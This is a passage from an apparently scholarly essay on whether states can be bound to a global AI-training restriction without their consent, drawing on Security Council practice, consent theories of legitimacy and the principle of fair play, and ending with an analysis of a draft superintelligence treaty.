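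The supporters have the better legal case. The Charter largely lets the Council decide what threatens the peace, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that governments must treat its resolutions as valid unless a court such as the ICJ agrees to review them and finds otherwise. Wang rejects the idea that the Council has a general legislative power but still considers resolution 1540 binding. Nearly all UN members have also reported to the Council on how they carry out the resolution, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought it void.

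But the critics are right that advance consent is a weak justification for this kind of rule. States that joined the UN in 1945 agreed that the Council could act against aggressors and other threats to peace, but it is much less clear that they agreed to let it write permanent criminal and export laws for everybody. The Council seems to have accepted this criticism, since Wang finds that it has largely avoided such resolutions over the past decade. Pakistan voted for resolution 1540, but in October 2025 it told a UN briefing that rules on disarmament and non-proliferation should come from multilateral negotiation. A UN summary of a 2025 Council meeting also describes a political deadlock over the programme of work of the committee that monitors the resolution and the appointment of its experts.

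### What the Council could do about an AI holdout

In the test case, the Council could bind the small state that has one large data centre. It would first have to determine that the planned training was a threat to the peace. It could then order the state to stop the training and order every UN member to withhold advanced chips. The state would be bound even if it had never joined the treaty or had persistently objected to a customary ban, because its duty would come from Article 25 of the UN Charter.

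The Council could instead adopt a general rule modelled on resolution 1540, which requires governments to control what private companies do with dangerous materials. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If an AI resolution used that definition, the small state could license the company, and the training would no longer be the act of a non-state actor. The resolution would therefore also have to forbid governments from authorising the training.

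All of this depends on the permanent members. The small state would be safe from the Council if one of them protected it, perhaps because the company that ran the data centre came from that member's country. Israel has no veto, but American support has helped keep the Council from going beyond its 1981 call for inspections.

A leading AI power would not need another permanent member to protect it if it were the United States or China. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes under Chapter VII. Either country could therefore veto both an order to stop its own AI training and the finding that the training threatened the peace. Permanent members sometimes block even rules they have already accepted. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan, that reaffirmed the ban on placing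 nuclear weapons in orbit, although the Outer Space Treaty has bound Russia to that ban since 1967.

The two leading AI powers might agree to a general rule that did not restrict their own companies, much as resolution 1540 did not restrict the five recognised nuclear arsenals. The rule would bind everyone else, and smaller states could make the complaint that India made in 1998.

If the Council were blocked, the treaty's parties could still cut off trade and finance on their own, as the United States and Japan did in 1998. The small state would be closer to Pakistan's position, since it would need foreign chips and money to run its data centre. A leading AI power would be better placed than India was, because companies in the treaty states would want its technology and customers and would probably start lobbying for exemptions at least as quickly as the wheat farmers did.

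## Does legitimate authority over a state require its consent?

India's complaint in 2004 that the Security Council was legislating for everybody was partly about legitimacy, which political philosophers usually understand as the right to rule. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) say this right means that an institution is morally justified in making rules and trying to get others to follow them, and that those others have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule.

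Consent theorists hold that no institution has this kind of authority over a state that has not accepted it.

### The case for consent

States matter morally because of the people who live in them. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, criticises the present role of consent but explains that it appeals because a state's freedom from outside control lets its citizens govern themselves, and because requiring its consent stops foreigners from imposing a rule on them for their own good. Voters can replace a government if they dislike what it has agreed to, but they cannot vote out an international conference.

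Consent also protects weak states. A small country can rarely outbargain a large one, but it can refuse to sign. The Swiss legal theorist Samantha Besson makes this point in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016). She adds that majority voting, the usual democratic alternative, is fair among citizens because each counts equally, whereas states are not equal individuals. For example, the 150 least populous UN members together have less than a quarter of the world's people.

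In a 1983 article, *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?*, the French jurist Prosper Weil argued that international law lets societies with very different values coexist peacefully because it does not require them to share a morality. He feared that if lawyers began to rank some rules above others in the name of the international community, a few powerful states would claim to speak for that community and impose their own values on the rest.

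One objection to requiring consent is that hardly anyone has consented to the laws of their own country, yet most people think those laws have authority. In *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, Lister (2011) draws on John Locke, the English philosopher who based government on the consent of the governed. Lister replies that cooperation between states is different. Nobody can realistically ask millions of citizens to approve each law, but there are fewer than 200 states, and they already have procedures for accepting and rejecting treaties. He exempts peremptory norms from the consent requirement, provided that the category stays narrow.

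Besson defends a role for consent without claiming that it creates authority. Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, she points out that a state can consent to do wrong, so consent alone cannot explain why anyone ought to obey. In her view, international law has authority mainly because it lets states act together when they reasonably disagree about what to do. A democracy may still exempt itself by refusing consent, because its refusal gives its people an equal voice. Dictatorships cannot claim this exemption, and even a democracy cannot use it to escape a basic duty such as the ban on torture.

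### Pressured governments and unrepresentative rulers

Consent means little if a state could not reasonably have refused. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak democracy joins the World Trade Organization (WTO) voluntarily, since staying out would be so costly. *Against Consent* (Guzman 2012) describes how, in the trade talks that created the WTO, rich countries made stronger protection of patents and copyright a condition of membership. Developing countries had long resisted such protection. They may have accepted it in exchange for better access to rich markets, but Guzman also considers the possibility that they had no real choice, because the WTO was about to replace the old trading system.

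Many governments also have a poor claim to speak for their people. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government which systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on to an institution by consenting to it. Elected leaders can misuse consent too. Pavel notes that the Philippines left the International Criminal Court after the court began looking into killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's anti-drug campaign. Duterte has been in the court's custody since March 2025, but only because the court kept its jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member.

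Even genuine consent to a treaty covers less than it seems to, because parliaments often leave later decisions to international officials over whom voters have very little influence. Buchanan and Keohane therefore suggest that states might have to renew their consent from time to time.

Consent theorists can accept all of this and ask for better consent. Besson already requires it to be free, fair and informed. The objection also casts more doubt on a state's acceptance of a rule than on its refusal. A poor country that signs because it fears losing its export markets may not really have agreed, but if it refuses despite that fear, its government's opposition to the rule is clear enough.

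Dictatorships are a harder case for consent theorists. Buchanan and Keohane say that requiring every state's consent would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies", and they are right that a tyrant's objection should not discredit an otherwise good institution. But the tyrant's subjects have not accepted the institution either, and the approval of 150 foreign governments does not express their will. Even if a ruler has no right to refuse on their behalf, it does not follow that anyone else has the right to decide for them.

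### A veto for every state

Guzman mainly objects that requiring consent blocks agreements that would benefit the world as a whole. Suppose cleaner factories would cost one state $10 million a year and bring it $4 million in benefits, while its downstream neighbour would gain $9 million. Together the two states would be $3 million better off, but the polluter would lose $6 million, so it refuses to consent.

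Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement may make some people worse off, but the winners gain more than the losers lose. The cleaner factories are a Kaldor-Hicks improvement but not a Pareto improvement. States whose consent is required will usually accept only Pareto improvements.

Consent theorists answer that the neighbour should pay the polluter. If it paid $7 million a year, the polluter would end up $1 million better off and the neighbour $2 million. Guzman agrees that this works in principle, but bargaining becomes much harder as the number of states grows. Twenty-three countries negotiated the original world trade agreement after the Second World War. By 2012 the WTO had 153 members, and they had spent about a decade on a new round of talks without finishing it.

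Guzman gives too little weight to what poor countries can gain from the power to refuse. China and India, for example, stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until its parties offered a fund for developing countries. If a majority could have bound them in 1987, rich countries would have had much less reason to offer the money. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

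The word "veto" is also misleading in many cases. As Besson notes, a treaty is valid among the states that join it, even if others stay out. One refusal defeats the treaty's purpose only if a single outsider can undo what the members achieve. Declining to join a postal union would not do that, but an outsider could do it with a dangerous pathogen or, if the warnings about it are right, an uncontrollable AI system.

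It is also unclear what would replace consent. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, found that formal international law on competition, climate change and the financing of terrorism remained largely consensual, but that states increasingly bypassed it through informal or unilateral measures, in which powerful states often had the advantage. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, point out that the article mainly describes this trend and does not set out to judge it. The findings support both sides, since they suggest that a strict consent requirement drives powerful states to act outside the law, but also that weak states do badly when consent matters less.

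Guzman's remedy is milder than his title suggests. He wants states to give more weight to the non-binding standards that international organisations and tribunals already produce. He does not propose a world legislature, and a state that rejected a standard would still be legally free to ignore it.

### Endangering others

Self-government is a weak justification for a decision that endangers foreigners. The German jurist Christian Tomuschat argued in lectures published in 1993 that every state comes into existence within a framework of basic rules that bind it even against its will. Pavel reaches a similar conclusion from the value of sovereignty. Stopping a country from harming others is not paternalistic, though forcing it to act for its own good may be. If every state may do whatever it has not agreed to avoid, each is exposed to whatever the others choose to do.

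Pavel gives the example of a North Atlantic fishing dispute. Canada withdrew its consent to have the ICJ hear cases about its fishery conservation measures. Two days later it adopted a law that allowed its officials to board Spanish and Portuguese ships in international waters. By limiting its consent, Canada protected its own freedom and made Spain's less secure. Lister would reduce this problem by making states wait six months to a year before they can leave a court's jurisdiction. Pavel replies that a government could plan further ahead.

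Consent theorists can accept that states have a duty not to endanger one another. Locke himself thought that people had a duty not to harm others before any government existed, and that this duty, unlike a government's authority, did not depend on their consent.

However, a duty not to endanger others is different from a duty to obey a particular institution's rules about how to avoid endangering them. Suppose a man keeps explosives in a terraced house. If he stores them carelessly, he wrongs his neighbours, whatever he has agreed to. Now suppose the other residents form an association and vote that everybody must use a certain steel cabinet. If he uses a different cabinet that is just as safe, he breaks their rule but endangers nobody. They may stop him from storing explosives dangerously, but it is much less clear that they may punish him for using a different cabinet.

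The distinction is harder to apply when people disagree about what is safe. Pavel borrows an argument from Immanuel Kant. Without public authority, people interpret their rights differently, nobody has the authority to impose an interpretation on the rest, and nobody can be sure that others will show restraint. Kant concluded that individuals must submit to common laws. Pavel thinks states likewise need some mandatory rules, though not a world government. She proposes revising the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* so that a majority or supermajority could decide matters such as climate change and the management of global commons. The revised convention would at first bind only the states that joined it, and would later bind the others as customary law.

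Kant's argument gives the man with the explosives a good reason to accept an independent inspector, but it does not show that he must accept the residents' association, whose members are parties to the dispute. Buchanan and Keohane likewise note that states may all agree that some institution is needed and still disagree about which one. Pavel would discount a state's dissent if the state refuses to help write shared rules, or if its alternative has too little support from other states to be workable. Refusal is a reasonable ground, but lack of support is a weaker one because an unpopular proposal may still be fair.

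### When should a state obey an institution it never accepted?

Raz's service conception, the best-known account of authority that does not rest on consent, justifies authority by its usefulness to those subject to it. On this view, an institution has authority over you if following its instructions would help you do what you already have reason to do better than relying on your own judgement would. For example, a health ministry with no toxicologists will probably protect people better by adopting an expert body's limits for lead in drinking water than by guessing. The ministry therefore has a reason to follow the limits whether or not its government helped choose the experts.

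On this account, an institution can have authority over one state and not over another. In the test case, an international AI agency might know far more than a small state with one large data centre, but less than a leading AI power whose companies build the systems. The agency would then have the least authority over the state whose AI training worried others most. Besson's emphasis on coordination partly solves this problem. Even an expert government may do better by following a common limit, because its rivals will limit their training only if it does the same. But a government that sincerely believes its companies' training is safe would not accept that it has a reason to limit it.

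Raz also recognises that it is sometimes more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Most of us would rather choose our own spouse than let a more reliable matchmaker do it. Besson uses this idea to give democratic consent a role. The idea is a good reason to let a country choose its own voting system or school curriculum, but a much weaker reason to let it decide for itself when a mistake could kill people elsewhere.

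Buchanan and Keohane judge the institution itself instead of comparing it with each state. They ask whether it avoids serious human rights violations, provides benefits that no feasible alternative could match, and keeps to its own procedures and goals. It must also publish enough information for outsiders to challenge its decisions and even its aims. An institution that fails one of these tests may still be legitimate if the alternatives are much worse.

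They still presume that an institution is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. But not every democracy has to agree. Switzerland's absence until 2002 did not make the UN illegitimate, and an institution that restrains unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging such a war objected.

An AI agency would struggle to meet the demand for openness, because it would have to explain why it set the danger threshold where it did, and some of the evidence might help people build dangerous systems or reveal companies' secrets. Independent experts with access to the confidential material could check its reasoning, though the public would then have to trust the experts. Legitimacy in Buchanan and Keohane's sense is weaker than a government's authority over its citizens, since it allows an institution to penalize non-compliance but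 does not by itself justify force.

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti compares states to families who once lived in separate mansions and now share a crowded apartment building. He argues that a government holds its power partly on behalf of humanity, so it must listen to foreigners whom its decisions affect and consider their interests. After doing so, it may often still put its own citizens first. Kumm (2016) similarly presumes that states may decide for themselves what counts as a problem and how to respond, unless there are good reasons for international law to intervene. Serious danger to people abroad is surely a good reason. But Benvenisti leaves the decision with the government, which can misjudge the danger even after hearing every objection.

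The philosopher Thomas Christiano keeps the consent requirement but limits the right to refuse. In his view, states have a duty to help solve morally urgent problems such as environmental catastrophe and threats to international security. They may reject a particular agreement only for a good reason, such as that it is unfair or would not work. A government that refuses because it wants the benefits without the burdens does not have a good reason, and others may put pressure on it.

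Christiano's position fits the distinction between avoiding danger and obeying an institution better than the others do, because the duty is to help solve the problem, not to accept whatever treaty the majority writes. But Christiano objects to worldwide democracy partly because peoples have unequal stakes in its decisions, which would make equal votes unfair. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that the real advantage of Christiano's scheme on this point is that states have moral discretion over whether to join an agreement. The duty to take part removes some of that discretion on urgent problems, so the unfairness may return when the most is at stake. Somebody must also judge whether a state's reasons are good enough, and the states that wrote the agreement are hardly impartial.

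### A democracy that says no

Suppose a democracy debates the AI treaty openly for a year, with a fair hearing for both sides, then votes against it and publishes the government's reasons. Besson's theory gives this refusal the most weight. The treaty's parties cannot dismiss it as a dictator's whim or the result of foreign pressure.

Even if the debate was fair, the people most at risk may not have been allowed to vote. Buchanan and Keohane consider this a general weakness of democracies, whose governments answer to their own citizens and not to everyone their decisions affect. If the training endangers people abroad, the vote shows that the government has its citizens' permission to take the risk, but they had no right to give it on behalf of anyone else.

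The vote therefore does more to justify the democracy's choice of institution than the danger to other countries. The democracy could reasonably decide that the treaty's agency was too secretive, or that its own inspectors were better. It would then owe other countries protection at least as good as the treaty's, and would have to let independent experts check that protection. If it did both, the treaty's parties would have little moral ground for complaint except that it had not joined. If it did neither, they could object to the danger without claiming any right to govern the country. The case is harder when the experts disagree about the risk. The government might then owe its neighbours some extra caution while the dispute continues, but it probably would not have to accept the neighbours' estimate as final.

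### A poor state that nobody invited

Now suppose richer countries negotiated the treaty without inviting a poor state. That state later plans to host a large data centre because it badly needs the revenue, but the treaty forbids the project and offers nothing in return.

This case is awkward for the service conception. If the agency's judgement about AI is better than the poor state's, the agency may have authority over the state even though the state was never consulted. On this view, excluding the state matters only if it made the rules worse. It might well have, since negotiators tend to overlook costs that fall on people who are absent. But most people would think the poor state had been wronged even if the rules were excellent.

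The other accounts explain that wrong more easily. Besson requires a fair procedure in which states take part as equals. On Benvenisti's account, the treaty's parties are trustees too, so they should have listened to the poor state before making rules that would burden it so heavily. Christiano would probably agree that the unfair terms are a good reason to reject the treaty.

None of this entitles the poor state to endanger others. It should not allow the data centre if it would train a system nobody could control, just as a hungry family may not rent its cellar to a bomb-maker. But the treaty's parties would have little standing to demand that the state obey every clause. They should first offer it a real part in revising the treaty and some help with its losses. Until they do, their best argument against the data centre is the danger it poses, and they would have to show that the danger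 is real.

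## Fair play and free riding among states

A state that rejects a treaty may still benefit from it. When other countries stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the layer recovers over every country, including any that still make them. The holdout seems to act unfairly even if its own output does little damage. Philosophers call the idea behind this complaint the principle of fair play, and it might give a state a moral duty to restrain itself even if it never consented.

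### The principle

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out the principle of fair play in 1955. He argued that people who limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to "a similar submission" from those who have benefited. In *The Principle of Fair Play*, Simmons (1979) compares Hart's statement with a fuller one that the American philosopher John Rawls published in 1964. Rawls described a just scheme that benefits everyone involved but works only if nearly all of them cooperate. Cooperating requires some sacrifice from each person, and anyone who expects the others to do their part could gain by not cooperating. Rawls held that people who have accepted the benefits of such a scheme must do their part.

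The temptation to free ride, which means enjoying a good without contributing to it, is greatest with public goods. *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (Klosko, 1987) defines these as goods that depend on many people's cooperation and that nobody can deny to particular individuals. National defence and clean air are examples.

Suppose ten states pollute the same sea. Stopping would cost a state $4 billion a year and save each of the ten, itself included, $1 billion. If all ten stop, each is $6 billion better off. If only nine stop, each of them is $5 billion better off, while the tenth gains $9 billion and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a state is $3 billion better off if it keeps polluting than if it stops. But if all ten reason this way, none stops and none gains anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a similar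 problem with climate change, in which nations will all end up worse off than if they had all limited their emissions.

The tenth state costs each of the others $1 billion, so they can accuse it of harming them as well as of being unfair. Fair play matters more when one state's contribution is too small for anybody to notice.

### Benefits nobody asked for

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the principle of fair play with an example. Your 364 adult neighbours find a public address system and draw up a rota, with each person spending a day playing records and telling stories. You sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you do not have to take it, because people cannot give you a benefit you never requested and then demand something in return. A state could make the same objection to a treaty that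 150 other governments drew up without asking it.

Simmons replies that fair play binds only people who accept a benefit, not those who merely receive it. He imagines a man called Jones who votes against digging a neighbourhood well, refuses to pay for it, and then takes water from it at night. Jones never consented to the scheme, but he owes a share of the cost because he went out of his way to get the water.

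Other benefits are hard to avoid, such as the safety that police patrols provide. Simmons thinks people can accept these too, but only if they know that a cooperative scheme provides them and consider them worth what they must contribute. In his example, Willie enjoys his neighbours' tidy gardens but would rather live somewhere ugly than give up his weekends to help. Simmons thinks Willie has not accepted the benefit and so owes nothing. He also doubts that most citizens have accepted the benefits of government in this sense, and so doubts that fair play can explain why they should obey the law. Rawls had stopped using it for that purpose by 1971.

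Klosko answers that Nozick's examples are persuasive only because the goods in them are trivial. He imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service. One of them would prefer to go about his business as usual, and the defence scheme has "simply sprung up around him". Klosko thinks he still has a duty to serve, because nobody can do without protection from a massacre. Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, lists the main conditions for such a duty:

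1. The good must be worth the recipients' effort in providing it.
2. The good must be "presumptively beneficial", meaning that one may assume it is indispensable for a satisfactory life.
3. Its benefits and burdens must be fairly distributed.

In the 1987 article he adds that the benefits must obviously outweigh the burdens for the community as a whole, and that the scheme's members must show this to anyone who never agreed to join. Stronger moral claims can override the duty, for example when someone conscientiously objects to fighting.

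In *Moral Free Riding*, Cullity (1995) argues that free riding can be wrong even when it harms nobody, because free riders allow themselves a privilege while depending on others to give it up. Cullity's example is a fisherman who keeps polluting a lake while all the other fishermen stop and pay to clean it. The fisherman never asked for a cleaner lake, but Cullity still considers the refusal to join them unfair.

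Cullity's own conditions differ somewhat from Klosko's. Cullity requires that taking part leave the person concerned better off overall, whereas Klosko looks at the community. It must also be acceptable for others to make similar demands. Cullity imagines elves who mend your shoes overnight and then send a bill. You may refuse to pay them, because practically everybody would be worse off if anyone could charge for unrequested services. The fishermen's demand passes this test. Finally, a refusal is not unfair if it is itself a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

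Klosko and Cullity are more convincing than Simmons about indispensable goods. Simmons would have to excuse a man who stays at home while his neighbours keep him alive, as long as he sincerely thought military service was too much to ask in return. Nozick's objection is still a good one against schemes that provide only conveniences.

### From people to states

Lefkowitz (2011), in *The Principle of Fairness and States’ Duty to Obey International Law*, argues that states have a fair-play duty to obey international law only if they accept its benefits, and that they are able to accept them. The acceptance requirement follows Simmons. Acceptance may be easier to establish for a government than for a private person. Many citizens never think about who keeps their air clean, but foreign ministries know which treaties exist and often say publicly what they think of them.

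However, this argument gives a holdout little reason to follow a treaty, because it supports obedience to existing law, which a non-party can obey while ignoring the treaty. Lefkowitz has also come to defend a different basis for the duty. According to *Publications in Philosophy of International Law*, a 2023 chapter argues that states must obey international law if and only if doing so would serve justice better than following their own judgement.

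Klosko's version is more useful here because he starts from a particular good and asks who should help to provide it. He wrote about citizens, though, and the indispensable goods on his list, such as physical security and protection from a hostile environment, are things that people need, rather than states themselves. A fair-play duty of states therefore makes most sense as one that a government owes on behalf of its population.

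Klosko also holds that people who benefit only incidentally have no fair-play duty to contribute. A country may be safer because its neighbour has a good police force, but that does not oblige it to help pay for the police. A treaty against a worldwide danger is different because it is meant to protect people everywhere.

Another question is who decides what each state owes. In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, Klosko (2025) discusses an objection by Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown, who argue that people can repay a benefit without following the rules of the scheme that provides it. For example, a runner who uses a path that the neighbours clean every Saturday might bake them cakes instead of helping. Klosko replies that people tend to overrate their own contributions. When a good is indispensable, he thinks they should decide their shares by democratic vote and all follow the result.

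States have no vote comparable to a citizen's. A conference of 150 governments does not give people an equal say, and the state that holds out may have had no part in it. Under Klosko's reply, a state therefore has more freedom than a citizen to choose how it contributes, as long as its contribution is as good. For some dangers, few alternatives would be as good. A government that allowed reckless AI training, for example, could not make up for it by donating money to safety research.

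### Protecting the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol comes close to meeting all of Klosko's conditions. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops, so it provides environmental protection that everyone needs. Once substitutes for CFCs were available, the benefit was clearly worth the cost.

The Montreal Protocol's fairness was more doubtful until its parties created the fund for developing countries in 1990. They could reasonably have accused China of free riding if it had still been outside the protocol in 1995, but the same accusation would have been weak in 1988, before the fund existed.

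Fair play probably did less to bring countries into the Protocol than the fund and the trade limits on non-parties did. But it explains why the parties could fairly expect others to join once the terms had improved.

### Nuclear non-proliferation

Protection from nuclear war is also indispensable, and the NPT has probably helped to provide it. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa gave up their weapons programmes, which made the rest of the world, including India, somewhat safer.

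India gains less than most countries from this restraint, because China and Pakistan, the two states it fears most, both have nuclear weapons. On Cullity's test, joining might well leave India worse off. Klosko would not excuse India for that reason alone. He points out that an army may send some soldiers on more dangerous missions than others, as long as it chooses them fairly.

The NPT distributes the burden of forgoing nuclear weapons unfairly, because its 1967 cut-off rewards five states for doing early what it forbids everyone else to do. India's charge of discrimination is therefore a strong answer to any claim that fair play requires it to disarm. Defenders of the treaty can reply that even countries without nuclear weapons are safer under it than in a world of thirty nuclear powers. That is probably true, but the treaty can benefit these countries and still burden them unfairly.

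Simmons's view could support a more modest duty, because he thinks people who accept a small share of a scheme's benefits may owe a small share of its burdens. If India welcomes other countries' restraint, it might owe them some restraint in return, such as not testing nuclear weapons and not spreading weapons technology. India already practices much of this restraint.

It also matters who complains, because Hart assigns the right to those who have submitted to the restriction. Brazil and South Africa can therefore accuse India of free riding with more justice than the United States or Russia can.

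### An AI restriction

In the test case, the treaty is supposed to provide safety from an AI catastrophe. That safety is clearly essential, but it is much harder to show that the holdout receives it.

Suppose ten states could each train one system above the danger threshold, and each training run carried a separate 1 per cent chance of a worldwide catastrophe. If all ten went ahead, the total risk would be almost 10 per cent. If nine refrained, it would be 1 per cent. The tenth state would then be a free rider, because it would owe most of its safety to the others' restraint while still endangering them.

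If each run carried a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, the restraint of nine states would hardly protect anyone once the tenth went ahead, so the tenth would have little to free ride on. The objection to its run would be that it would probably kill everyone. The appeal to fair play adds most when each run carries a modest risk and those risks accumulate.

The small state with one large data centre might argue that its restraint is pointless if a leading AI power carries on training. Klosko gives this argument some support, since he thinks that the citizens of Melos, a Greek island that faced an overwhelming Athenian force, had no duty to join a hopeless defence. But the small state's restraint is pointless only if its own training run would add almost nothing to the danger. In the example with ten states, each extra run adds about one percentage point, however many others are training.

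#### If the holdout denies the benefit

A leading AI power might say that its training is safe, so the treaty gives it no protection. On Simmons's view, sincerely denying the benefit would free it from any duty. Governments readily believe what suits them, so this makes the duty too easy to escape.

Klosko asks whether there are strong, reasonable grounds for thinking that people do, or should, regard the good as necessary. This is a better test, but to meet it the treaty's parties would have to show that the ban reduces a serious danger by enough to justify what everyone gives up. That would be difficult for a broad ban while researchers disagree about the danger, and easier for a narrow ban on systems that their own developers admit they cannot control.

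Koltonski (2016) argues in *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefit Proviso Mistake* that a person can have a duty of fairness even if the scheme leaves them worse off overall. If he is right, the AI power could not excuse itself merely by showing that its companies would lose more from the ban than its people would gain.

The holdout's behaviour may also show whether it believes what it says. If it calls such training harmless at home but urges its rivals to stop because the training is dangerous, it values the restraint it refuses to practise. The case is different if it wants its rivals to stop for its own commercial reasons. Cullity counts only the benefits that a scheme aims to produce, so if the polluting fisherman found treasure inside one of the healthier fish, the treasure would not count. Likewise, extra sales while competitors hold back would not by themselves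 make the AI power a free rider on a safety treaty.

#### If the holdout calls the terms unfair

Under Klosko's conditions, a poor state that nobody invited to the negotiations would have a good case against being bound, because a clearly unfair distribution of benefits and burdens removes the duty to comply. The parties would have to show that their terms were fair.

Cullity adds that the refusal has to be a genuine objection to the scheme. For example, gangsters who cheat their partners cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that extortion is wrong. A state that sincerely objected to the terms would say which ones it could accept, and would join if the parties agreed to them, as China and India did after the ozone fund was created. If a state instead found a new complaint after every concession, the others could reasonably conclude that it just wanted to keep training.

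#### If the holdout was there first

If a leading AI power gained its lead before anyone proposed a treaty, it was not free riding then, because nobody else was holding back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies another complaint that latecomers to a shared resource can make against earlier users who took more than their share. This complaint fits carbon dioxide well, since the atmosphere can take only so much before the climate changes dangerously, but it fits AI less well, because training a model does not use up a stock that other countries need.

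The latecomers' better complaint is about the treaty's terms. If the early developer could keep its existing models and nobody else could build equivalents, everyone else's restraint would protect its lead. The threshold would then work much like the NPT's 1967 date. Simmons thinks those who benefit most from a scheme owe the largest share of its burdens. The early developer might therefore have to share access to its models or pay for most of the inspections.

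None of this helps the case of an early developer that refuses to join. It would extend its lead, and it would also be safer because the others had stopped.

### Complaint and coercion

Cullity (2023) says that people who benefit from others' cooperation can be asked why they are not joining in on the same terms as everyone else. A state without an adequate answer acts wrongly, and the states that have accepted the treaty's limits are entitled to say so. But the state does not break the law by staying out, because benefiting from a treaty does not legally bind a state to it.

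A moral duty to contribute does not automatically give others a right to enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of villagers who build a fence to keep out tigers while one neighbour refuses to help. The neighbour is being unreasonable, but perhaps the others should simply build the fence and think less of him. In his 1987 article, Klosko assumes that some coercion is justified when citizens have a duty to cooperate, but he does not discuss this further.

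Cullity argues that the fishermen should not enforce their own complaint. If everyone who felt unfairly treated could use force, practically everybody would be worse off, so enforcement is a job for the police. No world police force exists to do this job for states, but Cullity does allow a scheme to use its own coercive methods if they pass the same tests. A treaty that claimed a right to coerce outsiders would probably fail those tests, because its parties would have to grant the same right to other groups. A military alliance could then claim that its neighbours had benefited from its protection and force them to pay.

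The parties have more freedom with benefits they can keep to themselves. If four people dig a well and a fifth declines to help, Klosko says, the four may refuse to give the fifth any water. The treaty's parties could likewise reserve shared computing facilities for states that accept the limits. They would need to be more careful about withholding safety research, because if a state was going ahead with the training anyway, doing so could make that training more dangerous for everyone.

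## A global AI restriction and the states that refuse it

At the United Nations in September 2026, world leaders called on states to rein in the race towards superintelligence. In *Statement*, on behalf of the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their appeals for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. Earlier that month, Perrigo (2026) had reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on bills in the United States and Britain that would prohibit such systems. A national ban leaves companies abroad free to keep developing them, so researchers have begun to draft treaties, which must specify what happens to a state that refuses to join.

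### A draft agreement led by two states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a complete draft agreement with a commentary on each article. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until somebody can build it safely. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Parties must also move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that inspectors can visit.

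Article I commits each party not to pursue superintelligence and to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against its development in non-party states. MIRI's *Summary* explains that this does not oblige parties to enforce the ban on non-party states. A party could take no action itself, but it presumably could not sell chips to a state that other parties were trying to cut off.

The draft also reserves most AI hardware for its members. Under Article VI, parties will normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-parties. Parties need permission even to sell non-parties other advanced chips, a category broad enough to include phone processors. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips over the internet, although according to the commentary, parties could ban this too. Scher and colleagues present the right to own and make chips as an incentive to join.

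If the parties find credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence or about to start, Article XII lets them take "Protective Actions", whether or not that state has joined. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the parties must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A Protective Action must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop when the threat ends. The attacking state must publish its reasons and may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

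Article II makes these powers much wider than they first appear. Under it, the parties are to assume that anyone who exceeds the draft's limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could destroy humanity. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 threshold. A non-party that trained a similar model to answer customers' questions would also be presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. That is a good reason for parties to accept a cautious limit themselves, but exceeding the limit is weak evidence of what an outsider intends.

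An Executive Council governs the agreement. It begins with the United States and China, may admit other members, and acts only when all its members agree. Other parties may recommend amendments, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it. A third state that joined would therefore accept the Council's future amendments in advance. American and Chinese inspectors must also approve every training run above the lower threshold, wherever it takes place. The commentary defends this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where AI power lies and that a small council can respond faster.

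Only parties can use the draft's complaints procedure, so a non-party that suffered a strike would have no right to challenge it there. The Council does review each Protective Action, but it needs consensus to make a finding, so the United States or China could block one against itself.

Under the draft, a state that leaves would remain subject to enforcement through Protective Actions. Before leaving, it must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

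### Holdouts who catch up

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China sign a limit on AI training and press all other states to sign. Some states outside the agreement may keep a modest ability to develop frontier AI. The paper recommends keeping the limit for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

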